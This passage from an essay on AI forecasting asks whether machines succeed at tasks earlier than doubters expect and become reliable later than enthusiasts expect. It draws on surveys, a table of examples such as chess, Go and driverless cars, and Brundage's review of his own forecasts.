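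Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found a similar pattern in predictions of human-level AI. Forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier ones that had already failed. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2016, researchers gave a median of 2061 when Grace asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when she asked about machines doing every occupation.

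*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, says that optimistic researchers may be more likely to answer surveys and that nobody has a track record of predicting general AI. Those objections apply less to forecasts about laundry or driving, which can be checked within a few years.

### First success early, reliability late?

The famous cases suggest that machines first succeed sooner than doubters expect and become fully reliable later than enthusiasts expect. Part of this is true by definition, because people are called doubters for predicting late dates and enthusiasts for predicting early ones. Both groups will usually be wrong if the actual date falls between their predictions.

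Selective quotation can produce the rest of the pattern. Suppose a hundred people forecast two events, a first success and reliable performance, and each turns out to be ten years away. For each event, half of them guess five years and half guess twenty, so as many people guess too early as too late. A writer who quotes the late guesses about the first success and the early guesses about reliability will still find the pattern. A fair test must also include the early guesses about the first success and the late guesses about reliability.

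| | First success | Reliable everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Came sooner than predicted | Go; recognising birds; the robot runner, by the 2022 survey | Taxis that stop anywhere, if remote help is allowed (Brooks) |
| Came later than predicted | Chess; the summer vision project; folding laundry as well as people | Driverless cars (Musk, Ford, Nissan); replacing radiologists (Hinton) |

Open Philanthropy (2016) recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. It took forty. According to the hover text of the xkcd strip about birds, Marvin Minsky gave some students a summer in the 1960s to make a computer identify objects in a scene. In both cases, the first success came decades later than expected.

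The claim about early first successes therefore doesn't hold in general. It fits the years since 2012 better, when data and computing power were growing quickly, but even then success with laundry came late. The claim about reliability has more support, at least for driving, where all eighteen predictions missed, which is hard to blame on selection alone. There is also good reason to expect it, since in Karpathy's march of nines most of the work comes after the first convincing demonstration. Surveys can't confirm this, because their questions are mostly about when a task will become feasible and hardly ever about when machines will do it reliably.

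Forecasters have done best where they had a measured trend to extend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 and found he was most accurate on familiar subjects and where he could extrapolate from numbers. He did worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field was. Go programs had public ratings to extrapolate from. Nobody outside the companies has comparable data on how often driverless cars misjudge an unusual scene or how often robots fail in ordinary homes, so most forecasts about them rest on demonstrations and announcements.
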